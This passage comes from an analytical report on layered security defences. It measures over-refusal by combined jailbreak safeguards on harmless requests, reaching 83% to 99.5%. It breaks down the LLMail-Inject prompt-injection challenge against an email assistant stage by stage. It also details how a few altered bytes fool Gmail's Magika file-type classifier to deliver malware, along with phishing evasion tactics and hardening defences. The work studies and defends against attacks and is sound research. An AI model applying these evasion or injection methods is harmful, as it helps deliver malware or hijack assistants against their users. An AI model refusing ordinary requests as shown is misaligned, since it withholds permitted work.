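The gap between predicted and measured risk was proportionally larger on Llama-2. For the six safeguards other than the guard, the predicted risk was 1.3%, but the measured risk was 6.3%. The refusal-priming prompt alone let through 5.3%, so adding the other five brought no visible benefit.

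The prediction can also be too high. In an earlier version of the Vicuna experiment, with a single run for each safeguard, the predicted residual risk from attacking the six safeguards separately was 19%. The attack on the assembled defence never succeeded, because the search couldn't find a prompt that satisfied all six at once. The later experiment used different thresholds, so it's hard to say how much of the change came from the search. A result of zero may mean only that the attacker didn't search well enough.

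### False refusals in the assembled defence

Separate tests also underestimated false refusals, predicting 60 in the earlier comparison when 83 were measured. The additional refusals came from combining the refusal-priming prompt with the aggregator, both of which change what the model generates. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the predicted refusal rate was 90%, but the full defence refused 398 (99.5%).

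The guard alone refused 26% of the harmless counterparts. Adding the other six safeguards raised false refusals to 83% without detectably reducing successful attacks. Adding the guard to the other six reduced successful attacks from 57% to 2% and raised false refusals only from 82% to 83%.

Refusal rates on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, because these harmless requests are designed to resemble harmful ones. The middle-layer probe, for example, blocked 26% of them at a threshold meant to block 1% of general instructions. The comparison between the guard and the full defence is still fair, since both were tested on the same requests.

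### What small, old models can show

The percentages should not be applied to current commercial systems. Both models are small and date from 2023, and most of the safeguards are much weaker than the classifiers Anthropic tested. Each attack also had to succeed with a single message, while a real attacker can spread a request over a conversation. The experiments still establish that, whatever the size of the model, a high correlation can arise without a shared flaw, and adding up the results of separate tests can give the wrong answer for the whole defence.

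Some evidence suggests that failures also overlap in newer systems. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that learned judges of AI agents' actions miss the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent.

Measuring the overlap becomes harder as defences improve. On Llama-2, the genetic search succeeded on only about 15% of requests without any safeguard, and the three baseline estimates, 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, varied too widely for a useful comparison with any pair. The full defence stopped all 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless request. If a stronger system let through one attack in a thousand, a tester would need about 10,000 attempts to see ten failures, and even ten would be too few to show much about whether two of its components tend to fail together.

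## What attackers do to defences in use

Researchers who attack a defence in the laboratory can show that a component fails under the method they chose, but not that anyone outside the laboratory would use that method. Someone who wants to deliver spam or steal passwords will use whatever works with the least effort, and evidence from working systems suggests that this is usually something simple.

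### Easier ways to fool a classifier

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this argument against research on image classifiers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Well over fifty papers on defences assumed roughly the same attacker, who receives a random input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes no human could detect, and found no compelling example.

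Several papers had described a hypothetical attack in which someone makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the same person could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

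Other examples come from real attacks. People who illegally stream a boxing match have to get it past a copyright detector, but their viewers will tolerate a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. Spammers make images from scratch. Malware authors can encrypt or rewrite most of a program, so they have no reason to limit themselves to a few small edits.

All of these attackers deliberately design inputs to fool a classifier, so the argument is no reason to trust classifiers more. An attacker who can change an input in any way is stronger than one who can make only small changes, so a classifier that resists small changes may still fail against large ones.

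Gilmer and colleagues also consider who moves first. If an attack doesn't depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples of it and train a new model on them. An attacker who uses the model to calculate changes to an input can recalculate them whenever the defender updates the model. Simple tricks should therefore stop working sooner, but some have worked for a long time.

### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

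In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) first looked for evidence of what attackers do in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They found no incident that they could trace to a gradient-based attack. Most white-box attacks are of this kind and use gradients to calculate their changes to an input.

They then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning, meaning large neural networks, to recognise phishing websites. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) appears to describe the same detector. The detector compares a page's appearance with that of well-known brands' websites. It treats the page as phishing if it strongly resembles a brand's website without being one, and as harmless if the resemblance is weak. Pages in between go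 into a queue for human analysts.

Apruzzese and colleagues report that the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022 alone. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked more closely at a small subset of the rest, and the website for their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The non-profit organisation MITRE lists the tactics in a record in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The counts below come from a copy of that record, PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*.

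| Tactic | Count |
|---|---|
| Changed style of company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropped logo | 20 |
| Company name left out | 16 |
| Logo image left out | 13 |
| Logo image replaced | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Obscured login | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so if they describe the 100 published pages, many pages combined tactics. Blurring a logo doesn't require a neural network, and Apruzzese and colleagues say such techniques have been known for decades. The learned component still failed to recognise these pages with confidence. Crude attacks, like sophisticated ones, can therefore make a classifier the weak part of a defence.

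However, the sample is poorly suited to finding sophisticated attacks because it contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. If an attacker calculated changes that gave a page a very low score, the detector would pass it as harmless and analysts would never see it. An analyst who did see such a page might still be unable to tell how the attacker had made it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such attacks, and call for forensic research that might detect them. Their data show that low-effort tactics are common and can work, but can't be used to estimate how often attackers use more advanced ones.

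The sources also disagree about whether these pages got past the whole defence. According to the ATLAS record, other components identified the phishing sites that had evaded the visual model. Draganovic and colleagues say that users saw the pages they studied, which date from late 2022. Both accounts could be true, because the samples come from different months and another component might have caught a page only after some people had visited it. If the other components caught the pages in time, the visual model's failures did little harm. Otherwise, improving the visual model could have protected people directly.

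In either case, the user is the last obstacle. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had evaded the detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised others. A blurred logo that confuses a classifier may also make a person suspicious. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made, but the researchers deliberately included both good and bad imitations, so the results don't show what share of evasive pages would deceive people.

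### Layers, queries and hours of work

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of actions, including attempts to learn about the system through repeated queries. All the layers combine machine learning with other techniques. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach.

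The detector's decision combines results from several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may not know which action triggered a block or whether machine learning was involved. This makes a query attack much harder than in experiments where the model returns a result for every query immediately.

According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the top layers can block most attacks, and the few that get through the detector require a huge effort. One co-author worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, which gave the team rare access but also means part of the evidence comes from the defender. A company can count the spam it blocks much more easily than the spam it misses. A high count in the first layers also would not show that they dominate risk, since later layers might have caught the same spam.

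The third case study is a contest from 2021. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, entrants received ten phishing websites and had to change the sites' source code without changing how the pages looked in a browser. They earned a point each time one of seven models gave a site a phishing probability below 0.1, up to a maximum of 70. The organisers broke ties by the number of queries.

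The winners used 320 queries, about four and a half times the minimum for a full solution, but submitted last. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject. Counting only queries would make the winners' attack seem to take less effort, although it may have taken much more time.

Research papers seldom measure the time attackers spend. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among 1,549 at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included the cost of human work. This makes it hard to tell from the literature which route into a system is cheapest.

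Building attack tools may cost attackers more than computation does. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious identifying marks. The transfer attack by McKenzie and colleagues described earlier is consistent with this, since it needed only about $30 of computing but considerable expertise. If better software reduces the need for that expertise, attackers may start to use methods that were not worth the trouble in 2022.

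### What later studies add

Much of the later support for these findings comes from the same evidence. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* announces a talk in which two of the original authors presented 11 evasion tactics that phishers use. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from ATLAS. In some, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. In others, academics had attacked a working product without malice, which shows that an attack is possible but gives little evidence of who would want to carry it out.

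*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to network intrusion detectors. Outsiders don't have these models' parameters, and the systems aren't designed to answer their queries. The paper also says there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so the claim adds little to what they found several years earlier.

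Nasr and colleagues agree that known cases are rare, but argue that an adversarial example was the easier way to get past Gmail's malware scanner. The two positions are compatible, because the easiest attack depends on the system. An attacker would have much less reason to blur logos by hand if the defender had published the exact model in use.

### Where attacks on an email assistant stopped

The phishing study examined only pages that had confused one component. LLMail-Inject, a public challenge run by Microsoft, recorded how far every attempt got. Entrants wrote emails containing prompt injections meant to make a language-model assistant send a message with particular content to a particular address.

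In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) analysed the challenge's 461,640 submissions, 370,724 from its first phase and 90,916 from its second. To succeed, an email had to reach the model through the assistant's search, get past the detection defences and cause the model to call its email tool with the correct destination and content.

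Hashmi and colleagues report each outcome as a share of all submissions. The last column below instead shows the share of submissions reaching each stage that were stopped there.

| Stage | Share of all submissions that reached it | Share of all submissions stopped there | Share of arrivals stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 1.84% | 1.8% |
| Detection | 98.16% | 49.66% | 50.6% |
| Tool call | 48.50% | 46.80% | 96.5% |
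| Correct destination and content | 1.70% | 0.98% | 57.6% |

The remaining 0.72% of submissions, about 3,300, succeeded fully. Detection stopped slightly more submissions than the tool-call stage, but the tool-call stage stopped a far larger share of those that reached it. The language model might therefore seem by far the better safeguard.

That conclusion would be premature, because the model's 96.5% covers only emails that had evaded detection. Disguising an instruction may also make it less likely to influence the model, as McKenzie and colleagues found with their staged attack. When the model makes no tool call, it may have misunderstood the instruction or summarised the email without recognising an attack. The last stage isn't really a safeguard, since a message with the wrong content is often just a failed attempt by the attacker.

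Other figures in the same paper suggest how much the order matters. Hashmi and colleagues report that 11.11% of submissions in the first phase and 6.31% in the second led to a tool call, or about 10.2% overall. This is six times the 1.70% that both evaded detection and led to a tool call. The most likely explanation is that the challenge recorded the model's response even when the defences had flagged the email.

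If so, about 17% of the detected emails led to a tool call, compared with 3.5% of those that evaded detection. The defences flagged only half of the emails, but that half included about five-sixths of the ones that would have made the model call a tool. Judging the detectors by the number of emails they stopped would therefore greatly understate their value.

Without detection, the share of submissions leading to a tool call would have risen from 1.70% to about 10.2%. If the model had acted on every email that evaded detection, the share would have risen to 48.5%. By risk achievement worth, the model would be the more important component, but a model that always obeys is an unrealistic comparison. These estimates also assume that entrants would have sent the same emails to a system without detectors. If different submissions faced different defences, that difference could also explain part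 of the gap between detected and undetected emails.

The success rate per submission is a poor guide to an attacker's chances. About one submission in 139 succeeded, but entrants could learn from earlier attempts, and someone who found a working email could send it again with small changes. Entrants also had a fixed goal and permission to keep trying, whereas a criminal risks losing an account but can look for an easier victim.

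The success rate fell from 0.814% in the first phase to 0.337% in the second, while the share of submissions that evaded detection barely changed, from 50.6% to 48.5%. Most of the decline therefore came after detection. The emails seem to have changed considerably between phases. Hashmi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which emails would evade the defences, and its F1 score was 0.821 on a random sample from both phases, but only 0.457 when it was trained on the first phase and tested on the second. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive cases the classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

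Hashmi and colleagues also recommend more attention to the tool call, because later stages were easier to predict. Their classifier scored 0.939 at predicting whether the destination was correct once the model had called the tool, even across phases, but only 0.053 at predicting whether an undetected email would trigger a call.

Those scores exaggerate the difference, because F1 can be high simply because most cases are positive. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so it does not depend on how common positive cases are, and guessing scores 0.5. It reverses the order, with 0.625 for the destination and 0.704 for the tool call. Checking a message before the assistant sends it may still be a good idea, since software can compare the recipient with what the user asked for, but these predictions are weak evidence for it.

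### Figures from deployed AI systems

AI developers can observe every stage of their own systems, but they decide which figures to publish. In Anthropic's two-stage defence, described earlier, the first stage passed 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the final system refused 0.05%. If both figures describe the same traffic, fewer than 1% of the conversations that reached the second stage ended in a refusal.

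This ratio is more useful for estimating computing costs than for judging security, since most of the forwarded conversations were presumably harmless. The number of harmful conversations that the first stage failed to forward matters more, and the company can't find it by counting refusals.

Tests by people trying to break the defence can reveal some of the attacks that the first classifier misses, but only for methods the testers think of. A company could also send a random sample of unflagged conversations through the second classifier. If one unflagged conversation in 100,000 were a missed attack, a sample of a million would contain about ten, and the second classifier might miss some of those too.

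## Gmail's malware scanner and the attack on its file-type classifier

Nasr and colleagues attacked Gmail's malware scanner with the permission of the team that runs it. They targeted Magika, the neural network that identifies an attachment's type so that Gmail can send it to a suitable scanner. Seven of the paper's ten authors had also worked on Magika, so Google was largely examining its own product. They tested Magika on more than a thousand files, but Gmail's whole defence on only one.

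### The path of an attachment

According to Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020), Gmail's scanner processes more than 300 billion attachments a week. It first compares each attachment with the signatures of known malware. It then identifies the file's type, because malicious code sits in different places in a PDF, a Word document and a Windows program. A scanner built for that type then examines the file.

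Gmail determines a file's type using rules about file extensions and Magika, its learned file-type classifier. Google's *File types blocked in Gmail* lists more than 50 extensions that Gmail refuses, even inside an archive. When Nasr and colleagues tried to attach sample.exe, Gmail blocked it immediately. A malicious PDF that kept its .pdf extension appeared to go straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika would have classified it. Magika's decision matters when the extension is missing or doesn't settle the type.

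The specialised scanners depend on correct file-type identification because they take files apart. Google describes one for Office documents that parses the file, extracts its macros (small programs embedded in the document), undoes attempts to disguise them and passes the results to a neural network. If Gmail sends a malicious Word document to a PDF scanner, that scanner is unlikely to look for macros. The Office scanner never receives the document, so retraining it would make no difference.

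A misrouted file still goes through other checks. Google says the Office scanner ran in parallel with older detectors and that all of them contributed to the final verdict. The new scanner increased daily detection of Office documents with malicious scripts by 10%, and by 150% during sudden bursts of attacks. If these are relative increases, the older detectors would have caught about 100 of every 110 malicious documents detected on an ordinary day and 100 of every 250 in a burst, so misrouting would have helped an attacker avoid about 9% of detections on an ordinary day and 60% in a burst. These figures date from 2020, when the scanner handled only Office documents, so they give only a rough idea of what a misrouted PDF would avoid today.

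Magika made Gmail better at catching ordinary malware. Google reports in its public release announcement, *Magika* (2024), that the tool identified file types 50% more accurately than the handwritten rules it replaced, which let Google send 11% more files to its specialised document scanners. In the research paper, also titled *Magika* (2024), Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues estimate that the Office scanners receive several million files a day that they would otherwise have missed. Removing Magika would close one route for skilled attackers but let through more malware from other attackers.

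### What Magika reads

The version of Magika that Nasr and colleagues attacked distinguishes 113 file types, of which 70 are binary formats such as PDF and 43 are text formats such as JavaScript. Its average F1 score was 99% on 1.2 million test files, and it takes about 6 milliseconds per file on a single processor when it handles many files at once. It reads only three 512-byte pieces of a file, from the beginning, middle and end, to keep the time constant for large files. It calculates a probability for each type and returns the most likely one that passes a threshold set for that type. If none passes, it returns a generic label for text or unknown data.

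An attacker can mislead Magika by changing only a few bytes because it reads so little of each file. In a file of 5 million bytes, the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads are 0.03%. Five altered bytes are a millionth of the file but 0.3% of what the classifier receives, a proportion that Nasr and colleagues consider typical of attacks on other classifiers. A classifier that read every byte might be harder to mislead with five changes, but it would be slower, and Gmail needs a fast one.

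An attacker who wants a PDF to miss the PDF scanner might only need to lower Magika's confidence enough that it returns a generic label, without making it choose a particular wrong type. Whether that works depends on what Gmail does with files it can't identify, which Google has not explained publicly. Gmail can hardly block them all. Google says that Magika reduced unidentified files to 3%, but that still amounts to billions of files a week across Gmail, its file-storage service Drive and its Safe Browsing service.

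### Attacks on the classifier alone

Google had published Magika's parameters, and Gmail used the same ones. Nasr and colleagues first guessed this, then sent several samples through Gmail and found that its version behaved like the public one. They could therefore mount a white-box attack. An attacker with the parameters can do all the searching for a successful alteration on a private computer before sending Gmail anything, so query limits and account bans offer little protection.

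The first test used 1,130 files, ten of each type. The attack could change any of the bytes that Magika reads, even if the file would no longer open. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of the files. More than half of the binary files needed fewer than three changed bytes, and nearly all needed no more than ten.

Nasr and colleagues sometimes call these files malicious, but few of them can have been known malware. They came from Magika's test set, and Fratantonio and colleagues had excluded every VirusTotal file that any antivirus engine flagged. A program has the same file type whether or not it is malicious, so the results probably also apply to malware in ordinary formats. But malware authors often disguise the structure of their files, which might make them easier or harder for the classifier to identify.

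The second test required the altered file to remain valid. Files in many formats begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, which an operating system may use to choose a program to open them, and some contain checksums or internal addresses that must stay correct. Nasr and colleagues prepared a separate method for each of seven formats: PDF, ZIP archives, Word documents, Excel spreadsheets, Linux programs, PNG images and JavaScript. Each method changed only parts of the file that do not affect how it works.

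| Test | Files | Changes allowed | Bytes changed for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1,130 files of 113 types | Any byte that Magika reads | 5 |
| Valid files | Seven common formats | Only bytes that don't affect the file's function | 13 |

With more changes, the second attack succeeded on every file. Word and Excel files needed the most changes. Nasr and colleagues say that most common binary formats have room for over a thousand harmless changes near the start of the file, so 13 fit easily. The main difficulty is probably preparing for each format separately, which takes detailed knowledge of how the format works. An attacker can then reuse that work on any number of files.

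A modified file can remain valid even if the malware in it no longer works. Nasr and colleagues ran only the malware from their proof of concept to check that it still worked, and this did not cover all seven formats. For the rest, the claim that the malware still works assumes that the altered bytes have no effect, which is plausible but less certain. The seven formats did not include Windows programs, an obvious vehicle for malware, although Nasr and colleagues expect other file types to behave similarly.

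The success rates also include any attack that makes Magika mislabel a file, even if the file would still reach a suitable scanner. A Word document mislabelled as a spreadsheet, for example, might go to a scanner that handles both. An attacker could aim for a label that sends the file to the wrong scanner, but the 90% figure measures how easily the classifier errs and only roughly indicates how often Gmail would misroute a file.

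### One file sent through Gmail

To test whether misclassification could let malware through the whole system, Nasr and colleagues chose a malicious PDF from VirusTotal that popular antivirus scanners did not detect. They avoided well-known viruses because Gmail's signature check would still have caught one after the few byte changes needed to make Magika misclassify it. They altered the file so that Magika no longer classified it as a PDF, and made further changes to evade older tools that identify file types by signature. They also removed the .pdf extension, since Gmail would have sent a file with that extension to the PDF scanner regardless of its classification. Gmail delivered the altered file to a second account that they controlled.

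The test shows that Gmail delivered a malicious file, but not that it did so because the classifier was fooled. Nasr and colleagues don't report that Gmail blocked the same PDF before they altered it. They chose the file because other scanners had missed it, so Gmail's PDF scanner might have missed it too. Removing the extension might have been enough by itself to get the file through. Sending four versions of the file, altered and unaltered, each with and without the extension, would have separated these possibilities.

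| Version of the PDF | What sending it would reveal | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with its extension | Whether the PDF scanner detects this malware | None |
| Original, without its extension | Whether removing the extension is enough | None |
| No extension, altered to evade the older type checks only | Whether Magika would still have sent it to the right scanner | None |
| No extension, altered to evade Magika and the older checks | Whether the complete attack works | Delivered |

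The case against Magika would be strong if Gmail had blocked the first three versions and delivered the fourth. The researchers may have seen something like this. They describe what happens to a malicious PDF that keeps its extension, and they write that they "again sent" the modified file, which suggests an earlier attempt. But they do not say whether that attempt used the same PDF or what Gmail did with it.

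In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (2012), Jana and Shmatikov used a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if the scanner recognised the original virus but not the altered file. They used simple viruses already in the scanners' databases, so when an altered file got through, the alteration was very likely the reason.

Even a delivered file may not infect the recipient's computer, because a file without an extension may not open when clicked. The PDF in the test opened correctly on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux that can recognise a file from its contents. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to add the extension, which could make some people suspicious. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that this may reduce the attack's effectiveness in practice.

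The paper reports a 90% success rate against Magika, measured on the classifier alone. For Gmail as a whole, it reports one success and doesn't say how many attempts failed. That success shows that the complete defence can fail, but it can't be used to calculate a breach rate. The paper's summary gives the 90% figure and says in the same sentence that the attack allowed malware to be sent over Gmail, so a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that 90% of malware would get through.

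### Was the classifier the easiest way in?

Nasr and colleagues treat Magika, the file-type classifier, as the weakest component of Gmail's defence, and argue that in this case an adversarial example was easier than other ways past the scanner. Unlike the phishers Apruzzese and colleagues studied, Gmail's attackers could download the model they had to fool. Nasr and colleagues call their attack largely a straightforward application of an earlier method for attacking language models, which two of them helped develop. The attack also leaves the malicious code unchanged, so an attacker can use existing malware instead of rewriting it to deceive a specialised scanner.

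These are good reasons to think the classifier was easy to attack, but Nasr and colleagues would also have had to attack the other components to show that it was the easiest. They did not measure how much work it would take to alter a malicious PDF until the PDF scanner itself missed it. They also did not compare their attack with ways of avoiding the attachment scanner, such as sending a link.

Their test also defeated two other components with very little work. They got past the signature check by choosing a suitable file from VirusTotal, and past the extension rules by removing the file's extension. Misleading Magika was probably the hardest step they describe. It was still the right step if deceiving the PDF scanner would have been harder, which is likely but remains an assumption.

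The earlier formula for a router's contribution to risk depends on how often an attacker can mislead the router and how often the right and wrong scanners would miss the malware. The study gives a good estimate only of the first. As a hypothetical example, suppose the wrong scanner misses 90% of malicious PDFs. If the PDF scanner misses 5%, an attacker who always misleads the router raises the risk by 85 percentage points. If the malware is so new that the PDF scanner misses 80%, the same attack raises the risk by only 10 points. A PDF that popular antivirus products have already missed may well be closer to the second case.

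An attacker could also mislead the type check without calculating anything from the model's parameters. Nasr and colleagues accept that an attacker might make random changes and keep whatever works, but assume that such an attacker would otherwise search much as they did. An attacker could also use a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) explains that a detector that recognises only one of the formats may never apply the right analysis to the other. Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge that Magika returns only one type per file, and leave its accuracy on polyglots for later work.

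The weakness is older than Magika. Jana and Shmatikov found 45 ways to make antivirus scanners misjudge a file's type or internal structure without changing the malicious code. All 36 scanners they tested were vulnerable to both kinds of attack. Three of the attacks got past Gmail's scanner, two by disguising the file's type and one by exploiting how the scanner read the file's structure. None of the attacks involved machine learning. Jana and Shmatikov argued that file processing had become the "weakest link" of malware defence, because a scanner that misreads a file can miss even the simplest virus.

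This history supports Nasr and colleagues' main point that identifying a file's type can be the vulnerable step. But it weakens any claim that the neural network created the problem, because handwritten rules can be even more fragile. Fratantonio and colleagues give the example of a widely used tool that labels a line of JavaScript correctly, but labels it plain text if there are spaces around an equals sign. If Google had gone back to rules, attackers would have needed different, perhaps simpler, tricks.

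The evidence is strong enough to justify hardening Magika. An attacker needed only public information to mislead it, the method worked across many formats, and in one case a malicious file reached an inbox after the researchers used the method. Google could decide this was worth fixing without knowing whether Magika was the weakest component. The evidence can't show how much safer users became, because that depends on what the attackers would have tried next.

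### Disclosure and the public model

Nasr and colleagues sent malware only to themselves. After finding the weakness, they worked with Google's engineers on a defence, which Gmail now uses. They say none of the attacks in the paper still work against the deployed system. They released the code for the defence but not the code for the attack, which universities can request.

The attack was easy to develop because Google had published Magika, the same model it used to protect Gmail. Google said in its 2024 announcement that publishing Magika would help other developers identify files more accurately and give researchers a reliable tool for doing so at scale. By November 2025, Magika had more than a million downloads a month, according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025).

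Fratantonio and colleagues at Google wrote in 2024 that attackers could use the public model to find small changes to a file that would mislead it. They thought that doing this automatically while keeping the file usable "may be non-trivial". Nasr and colleagues, several of whom had co-written the earlier paper, then managed it for seven file formats. Gmail was still using the published parameters until they disclosed the attack.

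Keeping a detector secret is not a dependable alternative. Jana and Shmatikov found dozens of weaknesses in commercial scanners without their source code, many of them with an automated tool, and got past Gmail's scanner without knowing which product it was. They describe hiding how a scanner processes files as a weak defence. Secrecy does force an attacker to experiment on the real service, which takes longer and gives the defender a chance to notice. An attacker with the exact model can avoid both the delay and the risk of being noticed.

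Google could have released one version of Magika and run a different one in Gmail. Other developers would still have had an accurate tool, but attackers would have had to rely on attacks against the public version also working on Gmail's. Google has since done this. A separate version doesn't guarantee safety, because attacks designed for one model often work on another.

Nasr and colleagues hope their work will encourage more companies to publish security research and tools. Their work is only modest evidence that publishing the model led to the flaw's discovery, since most of them had worked on Magika and presumably didn't need a public copy. The better argument for openness is that researchers elsewhere can now repeat the attack on the classifier and look for others.

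The change to Gmail does not protect organisations that use the public version of Magika unmodified. Google's *Magika* page on GitHub lists VirusTotal and abuse.ch, which collects information about malware, among the services that have adopted it. A wrong label may matter little on a website that only displays it to analysts. But a company that uses the published model to choose which scanner examines an attachment has the same weakness that Gmail had, unless it trains a private version.

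## Hardening one component without solving adversarial examples

After misleading Magika with a few altered bytes, Nasr and colleagues tried to make attacks on it hard enough that it would no longer be the weakest component of Gmail's defence. They did not try to make it impossible to fool.

Nasr and colleagues measured how much effort it takes to mislead the hardened classifier, but not how much effort the next-easiest way past the scanner takes. Together, the two measurements would show whether the hardening succeeded.

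All their defences assume that Gmail runs a private model instead of the published one. The attacker knows the published design and training code, and how the defence works apart from any secret values. The attacker can also collect similar files and train substitute models for a transfer attack. The researchers collected 20 million files to simulate this attacker, so a real one would need a lot of data and computing power.

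### Defences that fell to more substitute models

The simplest defence is to train the same network again from a different random starting point. Ten-byte alterations developed on one copy misled another 35% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with 90% for a direct attack on the published model, but that attack needed only five bytes, so the difference at ten bytes is probably a little larger.

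An attacker can respond by training several substitutes and looking for one alteration that fools them all, since it is less likely to depend on a quirk of a single model. Adding one substitute helped considerably, and with enough substitutes the attack became almost as effective as a direct one.

Nasr and colleagues then gave the private model a different architecture, changing the number and size of its layers. An attacker who had only the published model did worse than before. But when the substitutes had randomly varied architectures, the attack again succeeded more often as the number of substitutes grew.

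A third defence changed which bytes the private model reads. Instead of the usual three 512-byte pieces, it read the same total in pieces of different lengths from secret positions. This weakens a transfer attack because some of the altered bytes may lie outside what the model reads. The researchers overcame the defence by training up to 4,096 substitutes with different positions, which raised the success rate above 90%. Using the target's answers to narrow down the positions reduced the computing required, but the attack still needed more computing than an attack on a retrained copy.

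The fourth defence changed the published model instead. Transfer attacks work partly because the same byte changes push both models towards a mistake. A model's gradient shows which changes have the most effect, so Nasr and colleagues retrained the published model to minimise

classification error + λ × similarity between the two models' gradients

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. The published model remained accurate, and attacks developed on it alone transferred less well. An attacker who knew the method could still use it to train many substitutes of this kind, and the number of changed bytes needed for a 90% success rate then fell sharply.

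All four defences fail for much the same reason. The private model can plausibly differ from the public one in only a limited number of ways, and an attacker can cover enough of them by training more substitutes. The defences do reduce the success rate of an attacker who only downloads Magika and attacks that copy, and they have little effect on ordinary accuracy.

### The accuracy cost of adversarial training

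Adversarial training can make a model harder to fool. Nasr and colleagues altered files during training to mislead the published model, and taught the private model to label them correctly. They tried limits of five, ten and fifteen changed bytes.

The private model became more resistant to changes within the limit it had trained on, but once an attacker exceeded that limit, the attack success rate approached 100%. Most common binary formats have room for more than a thousand harmless changes, so a limit of fifteen bytes would be only a minor inconvenience to an attacker.

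The training also reduced Magika's accuracy on unaltered files, from 99% to 97% with the ten-byte limit and to below 90% with the fifteen-byte limit. In a million files, the drop to 97% means 20,000 more wrong labels.

Those errors could let through more ordinary malware. In the earlier router example, the right scanner misses 5% of malicious files and the wrong scanner misses 90%. If every wrong label sent a file to the wrong scanner, the share of ordinary malware missed would rise from 5.9% at 99% accuracy to 7.6% at 97%, and would exceed 13.5% if accuracy fell below 90%. The real increase would be smaller because some wrong labels still lead to a suitable scanner. But the extra ordinary malware could easily do more harm than the training prevents from skilled attackers.

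### Scrambling the bytes with a secret key

The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles a file's bytes before the network reads them. It uses part of AES, a standard encryption method, and works as follows:

1. The system extracts 1,536 bytes from the file, as before.
2. It divides them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes.
3. It applies one round of AES to each block, using a secret key.
4. It gives the scrambled bytes to a network that has learned to recognise file types from bytes scrambled with that key.

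A round of AES replaces each byte with another, moves the bytes around within the block, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with the key. Nobody needs to unscramble the bytes afterwards, because the network only has to identify the file's type and the recipient gets the original attachment.

The key hinders transfer attacks because changing a byte in a file alters the scrambled input one way under the attacker's key and another way under Gmail's. A change that pushes a substitute model towards the wrong answer may therefore not help against the real one. Several thousand substitutes were enough to cover the plausible reading positions, but they would cover only a negligible share of the possible keys.

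The network can still learn because the system encrypts each block separately with the same key, so a block that often appears at the start of a PDF, for example, always becomes the same encrypted block. Nasr and colleagues also tried a version of AES in which each block affects the next. This reduced accuracy much more, probably because the same 16 bytes then look different from one file to another.

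More rounds also reduce accuracy, because they remove the resemblance between similar blocks. Changing one byte of a 16-byte block affects four bytes after one standard round of AES and all 16 after two. A network can learn from partial resemblances, but after several rounds, blocks that started nearly identical have almost nothing in common. Encryption is meant to do this, which is why complete AES uses at least ten rounds.

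The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, compared with about 6 milliseconds for Magika as a whole. Three rounds would still take well under a millisecond, so accuracy, not speed, limits the number of rounds.

To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues trained 512 substitute models with different keys and looked for alterations that fooled all of them. With 50 changed bytes, the attack misled the private model 20% of the time. Changing 13 bytes had been enough to mislead the published model 90% of the time, even when the files had to remain valid.

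This is a large improvement, but the attacker's 20% success rate is for changes of 50 bytes. An attacker can usually change many more, and so could succeed more often. The test also used an eighth as many substitutes as the largest attack on the secret reading positions, so it doesn't show how the two defences compare against attackers with equal computing power.

Nasr and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining successes are ordinary classification errors unrelated to the substitutes. They found that large random changes could also mislead the protected model, which fits this explanation. Comparing 50 random changes with 50 calculated ones would show how much the substitutes still help.

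### What the secret does not protect

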